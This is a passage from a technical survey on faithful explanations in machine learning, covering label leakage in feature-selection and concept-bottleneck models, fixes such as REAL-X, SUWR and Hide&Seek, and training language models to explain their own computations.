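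Soft masks can also include exact zeros and ones. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) uses such masks and reports lower error on the beer ratings than with sampling.

### How the mask can carry the answer

Suppose an input has four features, each of which is 0 or 1 at random. The input belongs to class A if features 3 and 4 match, and to class B if they differ. Features 1 and 2 have no effect on the class. A faithful explanation must include both features 3 and 4, because knowing only one of them doesn't help predict the class.

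The selector receives all four features, so it can determine the class. It could then keep feature 1 for class A and feature 2 for class B. The predictor can ignore the kept feature's value and identify the class by whether feature 1 or feature 2 was kept. Accuracy is perfect, but the features selected as the explanation are only noise. With equally common classes and λ = 0.1, the losses are as follows.

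| What the selector keeps | Prediction loss | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features 3 and 4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Feature 1 for A, feature 2 for B | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Nothing for A, feature 1 for B | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Training favours the worthless explanations because they are shorter. Here, the positions of the ones and zeros are enough to cause leakage, which can also occur through concept scores or the wording of a written explanation.

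*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan et al., 2021) proved that this problem is general. If the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the pair reaches its lowest loss by keeping at most one feature per input. When the class is uncertain, the mask can encode class probabilities instead. Thirty features allow over a billion masks, and the predictor can learn a different set of probabilities for each.

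The researchers trained L2X to classify handwritten digits using one pixel out of 784. It was right 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a network that used the whole image. No single pixel contains enough information to classify digits this accurately, but the position of the chosen pixel can identify the digit.

They also proved that a selector can achieve the lowest loss while leaving out a feature that determines which other features matter. In their example of patients with chest pain, an abnormal level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, makes heart scans relevant to predicting death, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more informative. The selector can use the troponin level to choose whether to keep the scan or the X-ray. The predictor then applies the right rule for whichever it receives, and the explanation omits troponin.

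### Scoring selections with a separate predictor

Jethani and colleagues built EVAL-X to detect such codes. It scores selections with a predictor that has never been trained on the selector's masks. They train this predictor on random masks that keep each feature with probability one half, regardless of the input. These masks carry no information about the class, so the predictor has to use the feature values. With enough data and capacity, it learns the true probability of each class given any subset of features.

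In the four-feature example, this predictor would give each class a 50% probability when it received only feature 1. On the digit images, it showed large differences between methods with similar ordinary accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is close to chance. REAL-X, described below, is the researchers' own method.

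Two simpler checks have known faults. The first blanks out the unselected features and runs a model that was trained on complete inputs. A drop in accuracy may only reflect that these inputs are unlike anything in the model's training data. The second trains a new model on the selected features. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, warn that the new model can learn to predict the label from the pattern of selected features, so a selection can score highly even if it contains no useful values.

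A high score under EVAL-X also doesn't show that a classifier relied on the selected words. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) took the labels that a classifier had predicted for film reviews and picked the words most strongly associated with each label, using nothing else from the classifier. With only ten words per review, accuracy under EVAL-X was 83.7%, above the paper's cutoff for detecting encoded labels. The selected words carried evidence for the label, so EVAL-X could predict it from them whether or not the classifier had relied on them.

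Selecting only favourable evidence can also mislead a reader. *Don't be fooled* gives the example of a hospital note that a patient "denies chest pain". An explanation that omits "denies" might make the patient's chance of readmission appear to be 80% when the full note implies 55%. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define the problem as encoding the label, which happens when knowing which features were selected helps to predict the label even after their values are known.

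### Training the predictor on random masks

REAL-X turns the EVAL-X check into a training method. The developer trains the predictor on random masks, either before training the selector or alongside it, and never updates the predictor on the selector's choices. The selector learns to keep few features while enabling the predictor to perform well.

This removes the incentive for the code in the four-feature example. Given only feature 1 or feature 2, the predictor assigns each class a probability of 50%, for a prediction loss of 0.69, or 0.79 with the penalty. The honest selection, which keeps features 3 and 4, has a lower total loss of 0.20.

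Jethani and colleagues tested the methods on artificial data with eleven features, in which the sign of the eleventh determined which other features affected the label. Across three versions of the task, REAL-X always selected the eleventh feature. INVASE selected it 38% to 47% of the time, and L2X 24% to 62%.

In another test, the researchers trained the methods to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. Two radiologists ranked the selections for 50 X-rays by whether they contained enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, compared with 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. These rankings are useful because they do not depend on EVAL-X, which gives REAL-X an advantage because both train their predictors the same way.

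The main drawback is that the predictor has to handle every combination of features, including many that the selector will never choose. An application with 23 fields has over 8 million such combinations. REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features, which made up 10.7% of its selections on one version of the artificial task, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

Random masks do not eliminate leakage under a stricter definition. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) gives an example in which the task is to predict the sum of two independent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1.

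| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum | What the selector keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Feature 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Feature 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Feature 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

The predictor receives a different combination of mask and value for each row, so if it is jointly trained, it can recover the sum exactly from 37.5% of the features.

A predictor trained on random masks could not learn this code. Its best guess is 1.5 if it receives a single 1, 0.5 if it receives a single 0, and 1 if it receives nothing. But a selector with access to both features can still exploit these guesses. It could keep feature 1 when the two features match and nothing when they differ, so the choice to keep nothing would depend on the values it hides. The average squared error would be 0.125, half the error from always keeping one feature, even though the selector would keep only half a feature on average.

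To test for leakage, Oosterhuis and colleagues made a problem with ten binary features and calculated the best trade-off between accuracy and number of features possible without leakage. L2X, INVASE and REAL-X all did better than this limit, so all three leaked.

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) nevertheless lists REAL-X as a method that avoids leakage. The disagreement is partly about how to define leakage. Ellinson's team is concerned with predictors that learn to use the mask itself as a signal, which REAL-X prevents, while Oosterhuis's team counts any selection that depends on hidden values as leakage.

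### Selecting features one step at a time

Oosterhuis and colleagues proved that a selector has no leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the selected features, and not on the label or any hidden value. For the loan model, the probability of showing only the applicant's income could not depend on the postcode.

Their method, sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR), meets this condition by restricting what the selector receives. The selector starts with no features. At each step, it uses only the values revealed so far to decide whether to stop and, if not, what to reveal next. It can never hide a feature it has already revealed. If the postcode is still hidden at the end, it cannot have affected any of the selector's choices.

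The model has to make its first choice blind, without seeing any of the input. A loan model might always reveal income first, then reveal debts if the income is low and stop if it is high. It could not reveal debts first just for applicants from a certain district, because it would need to know the district before revealing anything. The researchers show that some blindness is unavoidable if every combination of feature values is possible. They also conjecture that, in this setting, SUWR can represent every selection rule that does not leak.

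In all three versions of the artificial task with the eleventh feature, SUWR selected that feature every time. In the first version, it found 98.0% of the relevant features, and 20.0% of its selections were irrelevant. REAL-X found 99.9%, but 41.9% of its selections were irrelevant. SUWR also predicted the labels better. The researchers suggest that leakage gives the other methods more ways to overfit, meaning to learn patterns in the training data that don't hold for new data.

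SUWR has to run the selector again at every step, which is slow for inputs with many features. For clothing images, the researchers reduced the number of steps by revealing pixels in patches of nine. The model correctly identified a pair of trousers from two patches and a bag from four, one of which was empty. These explanations may look odd, but the prediction could not have used any other part of the image.

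### Replacing hidden features with random values

Hide&Seek, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, keeps joint training but changes what the predictor receives in place of a hidden feature. Ellinson and colleagues motivate the method with the example of a café. When the temperature is below 20°C, the café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate. At 20°C or above, it depends on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea. Temperature is a switch feature because all that matters is whether it is below 20°C.

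Temperature is relevant every day, but if the program replaces hidden values with zero, the pair can hide the temperature on every warm day and use the zero to mean "warm". This lowers the penalty without making predictions less accurate, so the explanation omits temperature whenever the weather is warm.

The researchers proved that a pair can omit a switch feature at least as often as its most common range occurs and still have a lower loss than the honest pair. If 70% of days are warm, a pair can leave out temperature on 70% of days. The proof shows only that such a solution exists. Training may not find it, and other solutions may omit the feature even more often. In the artificial tasks, where each side of the switch is equally likely, the bound is 50%. INVASE identified the switch feature about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%, so both omitted it nearly as often as the bound.

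Hide&Seek replaces hidden values with random draws from the same feature in the data. If the café model hid the temperature on warm days, the predictor would sometimes receive a cold temperature and use the wrong rule. The selector gives each feature a mask value m between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives

m × true value + (1 − m) × random value

With m = 0.9, mixing a true income of 30,000 with a random income of 50,000 gives 32,000. This mixture changes smoothly with m, so the program can train both networks with an ordinary gradient.

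The penalty on the mask grows during training. At pass t of T through the data, the weight is

λ_t = λ_max × (t / T)²

Halfway through training, the penalty's weight is a quarter of its maximum. The researchers found that a strong penalty at the start can trap the networks in a poor solution. Starting with a weak penalty gives the predictor time to learn which features help before the networks have to drop any.

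Ellinson's team compared the methods on the same artificial tasks. The results below are for the first version with a switch feature, and the times are typical for the artificial data.

| Method | Relevant features found | Irrelevant share of selections | Time to train and run |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 44% | 65% | 3 seconds |
| INVASE | 90% | 4% | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| REAL-X | 98% | 15% | 1 minute 16 seconds |
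| Hide&Seek | 99% | 4% | 5 seconds |

Hide&Seek identified the switch feature at a median rate of 100% in all three versions. If INVASE had never missed this feature, it would have found over 99% of the relevant features, so leakage accounts for nearly all of INVASE's shortfall.

Small differences in these scores mean little, because results for the same method can vary widely between research teams. On this task, 10.7% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant in Jethani's test, compared with 41.9% in Oosterhuis's. The results for L2X were closer. It found 78.5% of the relevant features in Jethani's test and 79.2% in Oosterhuis's. Ellinson's team did not include SUWR in the comparison.

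The advantage was less consistent on data from 30,000 credit card holders, whose bills and payments in successive months are closely related. The researchers kept the real features but generated artificial labels, so they knew which features mattered. On the three tasks with a switch, Hide&Seek found 87% to 96% of the relevant features, but 28% to 39% of the features it selected were irrelevant. On one task without a switch, it found 67% of the relevant features, while INVASE found them all. When predicting real defaults, Hide&Seek ranked a defaulter above a non-defaulter 77.0% of the time, compared with 77.1% for INVASE.

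Hide&Seek lacks SUWR's guarantee because its theoretical argument against leakage requires a mask of only zeros and ones and replacement values that fit the features kept. In practice, it uses partial masks and draws each replacement separately, so a replacement may clash with the other values in a way that the predictor could learn to recognise. The researchers found no sign of this, even when the features were highly correlated. Partial masks also make the explanation less exact. A feature counts as selected only if its mask value is above 0.5, but at 0.4 the predictor still receives 40% of the feature's true value.

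### Uninformative words and early mistakes

With text, a selector can signal a label in many ways through words that mean little. It could keep full stops for positive reviews and commas for negative ones, or pick words near the start for one class and near the end for the other. Researchers call this degeneration. *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models* (Holvoet, 2025) tested for it with a fact-checking task. Each input was a claim and a passage from Wikipedia, and the model had to predict whether the passage supported or refuted the claim. A model trained on the passages alone was right only 56% of the time.

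Holvoet added a penalty for selecting any words from the claim. The selector learned to select none of them, but the classifier trained with it still reached 80% accuracy using a tenth of the text. A separate classifier, trained on full inputs, scored 49% on the same selections. The selector had evidently used the claim to work out the answer and passed it to its classifier through its choice of other words.

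That experiment pushed the model towards leakage, but leakage also appeared without the penalty. Depending on the random numbers used to start training, the selector kept between 2% and 94% of the claim. Some models that kept only 2% to 4% were right on at least 75% of the test examples.

Holvoet then tried a loss that penalises differences between the pair's output and the separate classifier's output on the selected words. Among the models with the best validation accuracy, the gap in accuracy between the pair and the separate classifier fell from 7 percentage points to 1 when the models kept 20% of the text, but rose from 3 points to 12 when they kept 10%.

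Joint training can also fail without any code. In the beer reviews, ratings for different aspects are correlated, so comments on smell help predict the rating for appearance. Suppose the selector happens to keep comments on smell early in training. The predictor learns to use them and reaches a loss of 0.02. If the selector then picks a phrase about colour, the loss rises to 0.05 because the predictor has had little training on such words. The update pushes the selector back towards smell, even though colour would give a loss of 0.01 once the predictor had learned to use it.

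Researchers call this interlocking, because each network has adapted to the other's mistake and neither can improve by changing alone. A check for leakage might not reveal it, because the comments on smell do help to predict the rating. *REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) describes one response, A2R, which adds a second predictor that uses the full text and guides the first.

### Separate training and what a selection leaves out

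FRESH avoids interlocking by training the selector and predictor separately. The developer first trains a classifier on full texts and ranks the words in each text by their importance to that classifier. A second classifier then learns to predict the label from the top-ranked words alone. The second classifier's performance doesn't affect which words are selected, so training cannot produce a shared code between the selector and predictor or cause them to reinforce each other's early mistakes.

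Leakage is still possible, because the ranking comes from a classifier that used the whole text. If the ranking favours punctuation in negative reviews, the second classifier can learn that punctuation means "negative". *Don't be fooled* identifies the same weakness in tests that train a new model on the selected features. The explanation also covers only how the second classifier uses the selected words, not how those words were chosen or how the first classifier makes its decisions.

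Even without leakage, a list of selected words does not show how the predictor used them. One loan model might select income and debts and compare the two, while another might select both but use only debts. Both models would give the same explanation. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini note that selected words can omit relationships between features, and that selecting words before predicting guarantees only sufficiency, meaning that the selected words are enough to produce the prediction. It does not guarantee comprehensiveness, which requires that removing those words would weaken the prediction. If the postcode alone would also have led to a denial, an explanation that lists income and debts is sufficient but not comprehensive.

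Like the faithfulness term of Atanasova and colleagues, REFER trains for both properties, but it also trains for agreement with words that people marked. It improved a combined score for faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy by 11% on e-SNLI and 3% on CoS-E over earlier methods. However, the faithfulness part of the score uses the same kinds of test as the training losses, and neither test shows how the model combines the words it keeps.

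## Explaining through named concepts

A list of selected pixels or words leaves the reader to work out what the model made of them. A concept bottleneck model gives its reasons in terms that people already use. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained such a network to identify bird species from photographs. It first scores 112 attributes, such as "wing colour: black", and then predicts the species from those scores alone. People labelled the attributes in the training data, and a concept loss compares the network's scores with these labels:

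total loss = label loss + λ × sum of the concept losses

The scores serve as the explanation, and a person can edit them. If the network mistakes an artefact on a knee X-ray for a bone spur, a radiologist can set "bone spur" to absent and get a new prediction. In a network that outputs its answer and reasons side by side, editing the reasons would not change the answer.

### Joint, sequential and independent training

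Joint training adjusts the whole network to lower the total loss. Sequential training first fits the concept scores to the human labels, then freezes the part of the network that produces them and trains the label predictor on the scores. Independent training trains the label predictor on the true concept labels, although in use it will receive predicted scores.

Koh and colleagues compared all three on the birds and on 36,369 knee X-rays. For each X-ray, the network predicted ten clinical concepts and then a severity grade from 0 to 3.

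| Training | Wrong species | Wrong bird concepts | Typical error in X-ray grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 17.5% | – | 0.441 |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy on the bird images but not on the X-rays. Joint training recovered most of the lost accuracy because it lets the label loss adjust the concept scores.

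Independent training has the advantage once someone corrects the concepts. Replacing two predicted X-ray concepts with their true values cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model had the lowest error, since its label predictor had been trained on true concepts. Corrections slightly increased the error of a joint model trained with λ = 0.01 instead of 1, because its concept scores no longer matched their stated meaning.

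The bird results are optimistic because the simulated experts never made mistakes. Koh's team also used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same attributes, so a network could recognise a crow first and then fill in "black wings". *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri et al., 2026) tested six bird models on synthetic images in which one attribute had changed. The models detected the new attribute only 28% to 34% of the time, worse than chance. The researchers suggest that such models memorise the attributes of each class. If so, the species is still computed from the concept scores, but a crow's scores reflect what crows usually look like rather than what the network found in the picture.

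### How a concept score can carry the class

Suppose a lender's model scores the concept "heavy debts" from 0 to 1, and the screen shows "present" for any score above 0.5. A group of applicants all have heavy debts, but half live in a district where the training label is "deny" and half in one where it is "approve". The network could give the first half a score of 0.97 and the second half 0.93. The screen would show "heavy debts: present" for everyone, but the label predictor could deny any loan with a score above 0.95. The exact score would then encode the applicant's district, much as the choice of features encoded information in a selector's mask.

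| Scores | Label loss | Concept loss | Total at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 for everyone | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| 0.97 or 0.93, by district | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The honest scores would have the lower total only if λ exceeded about 33. Even then, the network could switch to 0.97 and 0.96, which would incur a smaller penalty and work just as well. The code also makes corrections unsafe. If a loan officer confirms that an approved applicant has heavy debts and changes 0.93 to 1, the model denies the loan.

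Joint training encourages this kind of leakage, but in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found it without joint training. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained a network to score the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", which were both false for every remaining image. They then froze the network and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. The second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

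The score for the concept "4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". An image that looks a little like a 4 scores higher than one that looks nothing like it, so the score describes the image's general shape even when the answer is "no". The training did not require the score to encode this extra information.

Leakage is worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another test, the label depended on whether at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the researchers supplied concepts for only two of them. A classifier given the true values of those two concepts ranked a positive case above a negative one 87.5% of the time. The jointly trained bottleneck did so 99.9% of the time, so its two scores must have carried information about the third quantity. Adding a spare, unlabelled unit did not stop the leakage, because the unit did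 not reliably learn the missing concept. In a further experiment, making the concept representations uncorrelated did not stop it either, because uncorrelated numbers can still carry information about each other.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define a concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for each concept:

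CTL = max( 0, [ I(predicted concept; label) − I(true concept; label) ] / H(label) )

I is the mutual information between a concept and the label, and H is the total uncertainty about the label. In the loan example, the true concept is the same for everyone, so it gives no information about the decision, while the predicted score determines the decision. CTL is therefore 1, its maximum. A companion score measures how much more information the predicted concepts contain about each other than the true ones do.

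Leakage can be invisible in ordinary accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of simple 3D shapes, with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01. Both predicted every concept and every label correctly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, label accuracy stayed at 100% for the λ = 0.1 model but fell to about 33% for the other. Across eight datasets, models with higher CTL tended to lose more accuracy after this replacement, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.84.

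Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and training often failed at values above about 10. Leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons when the researchers removed concepts, and in 7 of 9 when the label predictor was too simple for the task. Leakage is also inherent in concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score. Removing up to 90% of the bird concepts from these models' training barely changed their accuracy, so their accuracy can't depend on the named concepts.

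A low CTL does not prove that an explanation is faithful. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a score of 0.002 for one architecture, compared with 0.052 for a standard bottleneck, even though that architecture predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. CTL also examines one concept at a time, so it can miss information spread thinly over many. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) avoids this by training one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones. If the predicted concepts give better results, they must contain extra information.

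*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) checks for leakage more directly. It shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that they no longer carry information about the image or its class, and retrains the model. Any accuracy above chance must then come from leakage. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage in this test or a second one. A label-free model, which learns its concepts without human annotation, leaked strongly through its continuous scores.

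### Rounding the scores and what it costs

One remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the label predictor receives it. Scores of 0.93 and 0.97 both become 1, which removes the code. Alshami and colleagues found almost no leakage in hard models, which pass on only yes-or-no concepts. Soft models, which pass on continuous scores or lists of numbers, leaked on every dataset. How much rounding reduced performance depended on how well the concepts described the classes.

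| Dataset | Hard models | Soft models | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Pascal-Part (object parts) | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| PartImageNet (object parts) | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and a classifier given the true concepts gets about 12% right. The soft models predict at least 98% of the concepts correctly, but most of their classification accuracy must come from information that the concept labels do not contain. A user could therefore check the concepts, find almost no errors, and still not know why the model chose its answer.

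Rounding also discards the network's uncertainty. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) recovers some of it by running the network many times with random units switched off, rounding each result and then averaging. Averaging the unrounded scores still leaked information. Yes-or-no concepts can also leak information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless ones captured a surprising amount about the digit images. Independent training helps prevent this, because a label predictor trained only on true concepts has no chance to learn a code.

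*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes training each concept's representation to hold only information about that concept. In the tests by Alshami's team, this model had the best accuracy of any bottleneck model on the birds and on Pascal-Part. But it predicted only 72% of the bird concepts and 77% of the part concepts correctly, while every other model got at least 95% right.

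*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that eliminating leakage is the wrong goal when the concept list is incomplete, as it usually is in practice. Its example is a bird model with 22 of the 112 concepts and 500 extra unlabeled numbers. Training also penalizes label errors made when all 22 concepts are set to their true values. This encourages the extra numbers to supply what the concepts lack, and the label predictor to respond when someone corrects a concept. The model identified 73.3% of birds, compared with 47.6% for a non-leaky model with the same concepts. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, and correcting the concepts raised the leaky model's accuracy further.

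This is a strong case for leakage if the aim is an accurate model that people can correct, but a weaker one if the aim is a faithful explanation, because the 26-point gain comes from unnamed numbers. In a loan model, those numbers could encode the postcode. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list of concepts. But a non-leaky model's output, right or wrong, follows entirely from the concepts it lists. Such a model leaves unexplained only the part of the correct answer that it fails to predict.

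### Concepts that the network learns

A network can also learn its own concepts, which avoids the need for human labels. The self-explaining neural network of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, computes a small set of concept values, h, and a relevance score, θ, for each. In its simplest form, the prediction is the sum of their products:

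f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

The explanation lists the concept values and their relevance scores. The scores resemble the coefficients of a linear model, where a coefficient of 3 means that one more unit of a feature adds 3 to the output. But a neural network computes the scores from the whole input, so they can change as the input does.

Suppose a loan model has a single concept, debt, whose relevance is 6 minus the debt. For an applicant with 3 units of debt, the relevance is 3 and the risk score is 3 × 3 = 9. Another unit of debt lowers the relevance to 2 and the risk score to 2 × 4 = 8. A reader who assumed the relevance would stay at 3 would expect the score to rise to 12.

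To prevent this, the researchers penalise the difference between how the output really changes and how it would change if the relevance scores were fixed:

stability penalty = ‖ ∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x) ‖

∇f is the rate at which the output changes with each input feature, and J contains the rates at which the concepts change. In the loan example, the output is momentarily flat at 3 units of debt, so the penalty is |0 − 3| = 3. The full loss is

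label loss + λ × stability penalty + ξ × reconstruction loss

where λ weights only the stability penalty. The reconstruction loss makes the concepts retain enough information to rebuild the input.

If the penalty is close to zero for an applicant, the relevance scores correctly give the effect of small changes to that application. They may be wrong about large changes, such as a move to another district. Training reduces the penalty only on average, so it may remain high for some applicants.

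The penalty does not give the concepts a clear meaning. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call this part of the problem "more subjective", and illustrate each concept with the training examples that score highest on it. A learned concept could mix income with postcode and still have a stable relevance score. When Koh and colleagues tried to read clinical concepts from a self-explaining network trained on the knee X-rays, the typical error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the concept bottlenecks.

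On handwritten digits, accuracy fell only from 99.1% without the stability penalty to 98.7% at the strongest setting. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation*, by Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, later reported a larger gap in accuracy on harder images. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, a self-explaining network scored 77.8% and an ordinary one 84.7%.

### Training an interpreter beside the predictor

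Parekh and colleagues avoid this cost by letting the prediction bypass the explanation. Their method, FLINT, trains an ordinary network as the predictor and a smaller interpreter alongside it. The interpreter reads some of the predictor's hidden layers, converts them into a few dozen learned concepts, and uses a linear classifier to guess the predictor's answer. The loss is

prediction loss + β × output mismatch + γ × reconstruction loss + δ × conciseness term

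The output mismatch term penalises differences between the interpreter's output and the predictor's. The conciseness term favours using few concepts for each image but different concepts across images. Introducing all the terms at once often made training fail, so the researchers began with the prediction and reconstruction losses, then added the output mismatch term in the third pass through the data and the conciseness term in the fourth.

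On four image datasets, training the predictor with an interpreter changed its accuracy by at most half a point compared with training the same network alone. The interpreter chose the same class as the predictor for 90.8% to 98.7% of images. In a survey of 20 people, 77.5% of responses agreed with correct descriptions of what the learned concepts showed, and 83.7% rejected false ones.

None of these results shows that the interpreter and the predictor reach their answers for the same reasons. Suppose a loan predictor penalises certain postcodes, and incomes are lower there. An interpreter could match most of its decisions by using income instead. The interpreter can find the postcode signal in the predictor's hidden layers, but it is trained only to give the same answer. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that complete faithfulness "cannot be guaranteed", because the two networks differ in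 their final layers. They suggest that a developer who puts faithfulness first could let the interpreter make the decisions. In their tests, this would have lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 0.6 points on three of the datasets and by 3.7 points on images of clothing.

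## Making training explanations from measured causes

FLINT trains its interpreter to match the predictor's answers, not to find their causes. A developer can instead change the postcode on a loan application, record whether the target model's decision changes, and train the explainer to report the result. The reference explanation then comes from the model's behaviour, so it can include a cause that no loan officer would have written down.

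### From an experiment to a training sentence

Li, Guo and colleagues at MIT and the research lab Transluce applied this approach to language models in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026). In one experiment, they added hints to multiple-choice questions. Suppose the question is which planet is closest to the Sun, and the options are (A) Venus, (B) Mars, (C) Mercury and (D) Earth. The prompt ends with a hint that the answer is B, and the target model answers B. When the developer deletes the hint and runs the model again, it answers C.

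These two runs produce one training example. The prompt contains the question with its hint and asks how removing the hint would change the answer. The reference explanation is "The most likely output would change to Answer: C". If the model had answered B both times, the reference would be that the output would remain unchanged from B. The reference records what the target model did, even when the model's answer was wrong, so if the model had chosen Venus without the hint, the reference would name A.

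The explainer then learns to write the reference sentence. If it gives a probability of 0.5 to "would change" and then 0.6 to C, the loss from these two choices is −log(0.5 × 0.6), or about 1.20. The general form is

explanation loss = −average over q of log p( T(M, q) | q )

where M is the target model and q is a question about it. T is the procedure that runs the experiment and writes up the result, and p is the probability that the explainer gives to that text. This is the same loss that developers use to imitate human explanations, with an experiment in place of the human.

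Li and colleagues did not combine it with a prediction loss. They kept the target model fixed and trained a separate explainer, which started as a copy of the target in the "self-explanation" experiments. Belinda Li, the lead author, notes in the essay *Introspective Interpretability* that training the target model itself could change its answers and make the labels outdated.

The researchers asked three kinds of question.

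| Question | Experiment | Example of a reference explanation |
|---|---|---|
| What does this feature represent? | Find the text that activates it | "City names" |
| What would replacing this activation do? | Copy in an activation from another input | The output would change to "Italy" |
| What would removing this part of the input do? | Delete it and run the model again | The answer would change to C |

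### Describing features

A feature is a direction in a network's activations that tends to be active for a particular kind of input. If a feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The features came from sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many such directions.

To score a description, the researchers gave it to a simulator, a language model that uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on each word of a text. The best description is the one that leads to predictions that correlate most closely with the real activity. They trained the explainer on existing descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public database. They inserted each feature's list of numbers into the explainer where the representation of a word would normally go, and the explainer learned to write the feature's description.

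The target model was Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers tested three methods on 1,550 features held out of training, and another language model judged how well each description matched the one in the database. On a scale of 0 to 100, the trained self-explainer scored 76.2. A nearest-neighbour method, which finds the most similar training feature and copies its description, scored 58.5. The third method inserted the feature into an untrained Llama-3.1-8B and asked it to define the "word". It scored 40.1, even though the researchers tried five strengths for each feature and counted the best result. The self-explainer's lead over the nearest-neighbour method suggests that it had learned to do more than reuse the descriptions of similar training features.

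Errors in the reference descriptions make the judge's scores hard to interpret. Of 100 explainer descriptions that the judge scored at zero, the researchers attributed only about 27% to mistakes by the explainer and 43.5% to poor reference descriptions. For example, one feature was active on phrases such as "rather than", but the database described it as technical terms about computation. The explainer correctly described it as phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts. The simulator scored the explainer's descriptions slightly higher than the database's, at 45.1 versus 43.3.

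In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) also produced descriptions that were better than their training labels. They left the language model unchanged and trained only a small adapter, with a few thousand parameters, that adjusts an activation before it is fed back into the model. An adapter this small is unlikely to teach a model to interpret activations from scratch, which suggests that the model already had much of the ability.

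Even a perfect feature description would not establish a cause, because the procedure records when a feature is active without changing it. A loan model could have a feature that is active for certain postcodes but has no effect on the decision. Patching and ablation experiments do measure effects on the output.

### How much of the advantage comes from being the same model

Li and colleagues also trained other models on the same feature descriptions to test for privileged access, a model's ability to explain itself better than another model trained on the same data about it. The table compares the explainers' results on the held-out features and on full activations, which are harder because the explainers had trained only on single features. The last column shows how similar each explainer's activations are to the target's when both process the same text.

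| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Features (judge) | Full activations (simulator) | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 | Same model |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 96.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 85.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, fitted projection | 74.1 | 33.8 | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 12.6 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 0.1% |

The 70-billion-parameter Llama is more capable than the target, but its activations are twice as long, so a projection is needed to convert the target's activations into the large model's format. With a random projection, the large model has to learn this conversion while it learns to write descriptions. The researchers also tried fitting the projection beforehand. They ran both models on the same text and adjusted the projection until the target's converted activations were as close as possible to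 the large model's own.

Fitting the projection reduced the large model's deficit from 12.3 points to 2.1 on features, and from 37.1 to 15.9 on full activations. It gave the large model a better translation of the numbers but no examples of correct descriptions. Much of the apparent self-advantage therefore comes from a copy of the target already using the same internal code. This experiment can't show whether the remaining gap means that a copy has some further advantage or only that a simple projection translates imperfectly.

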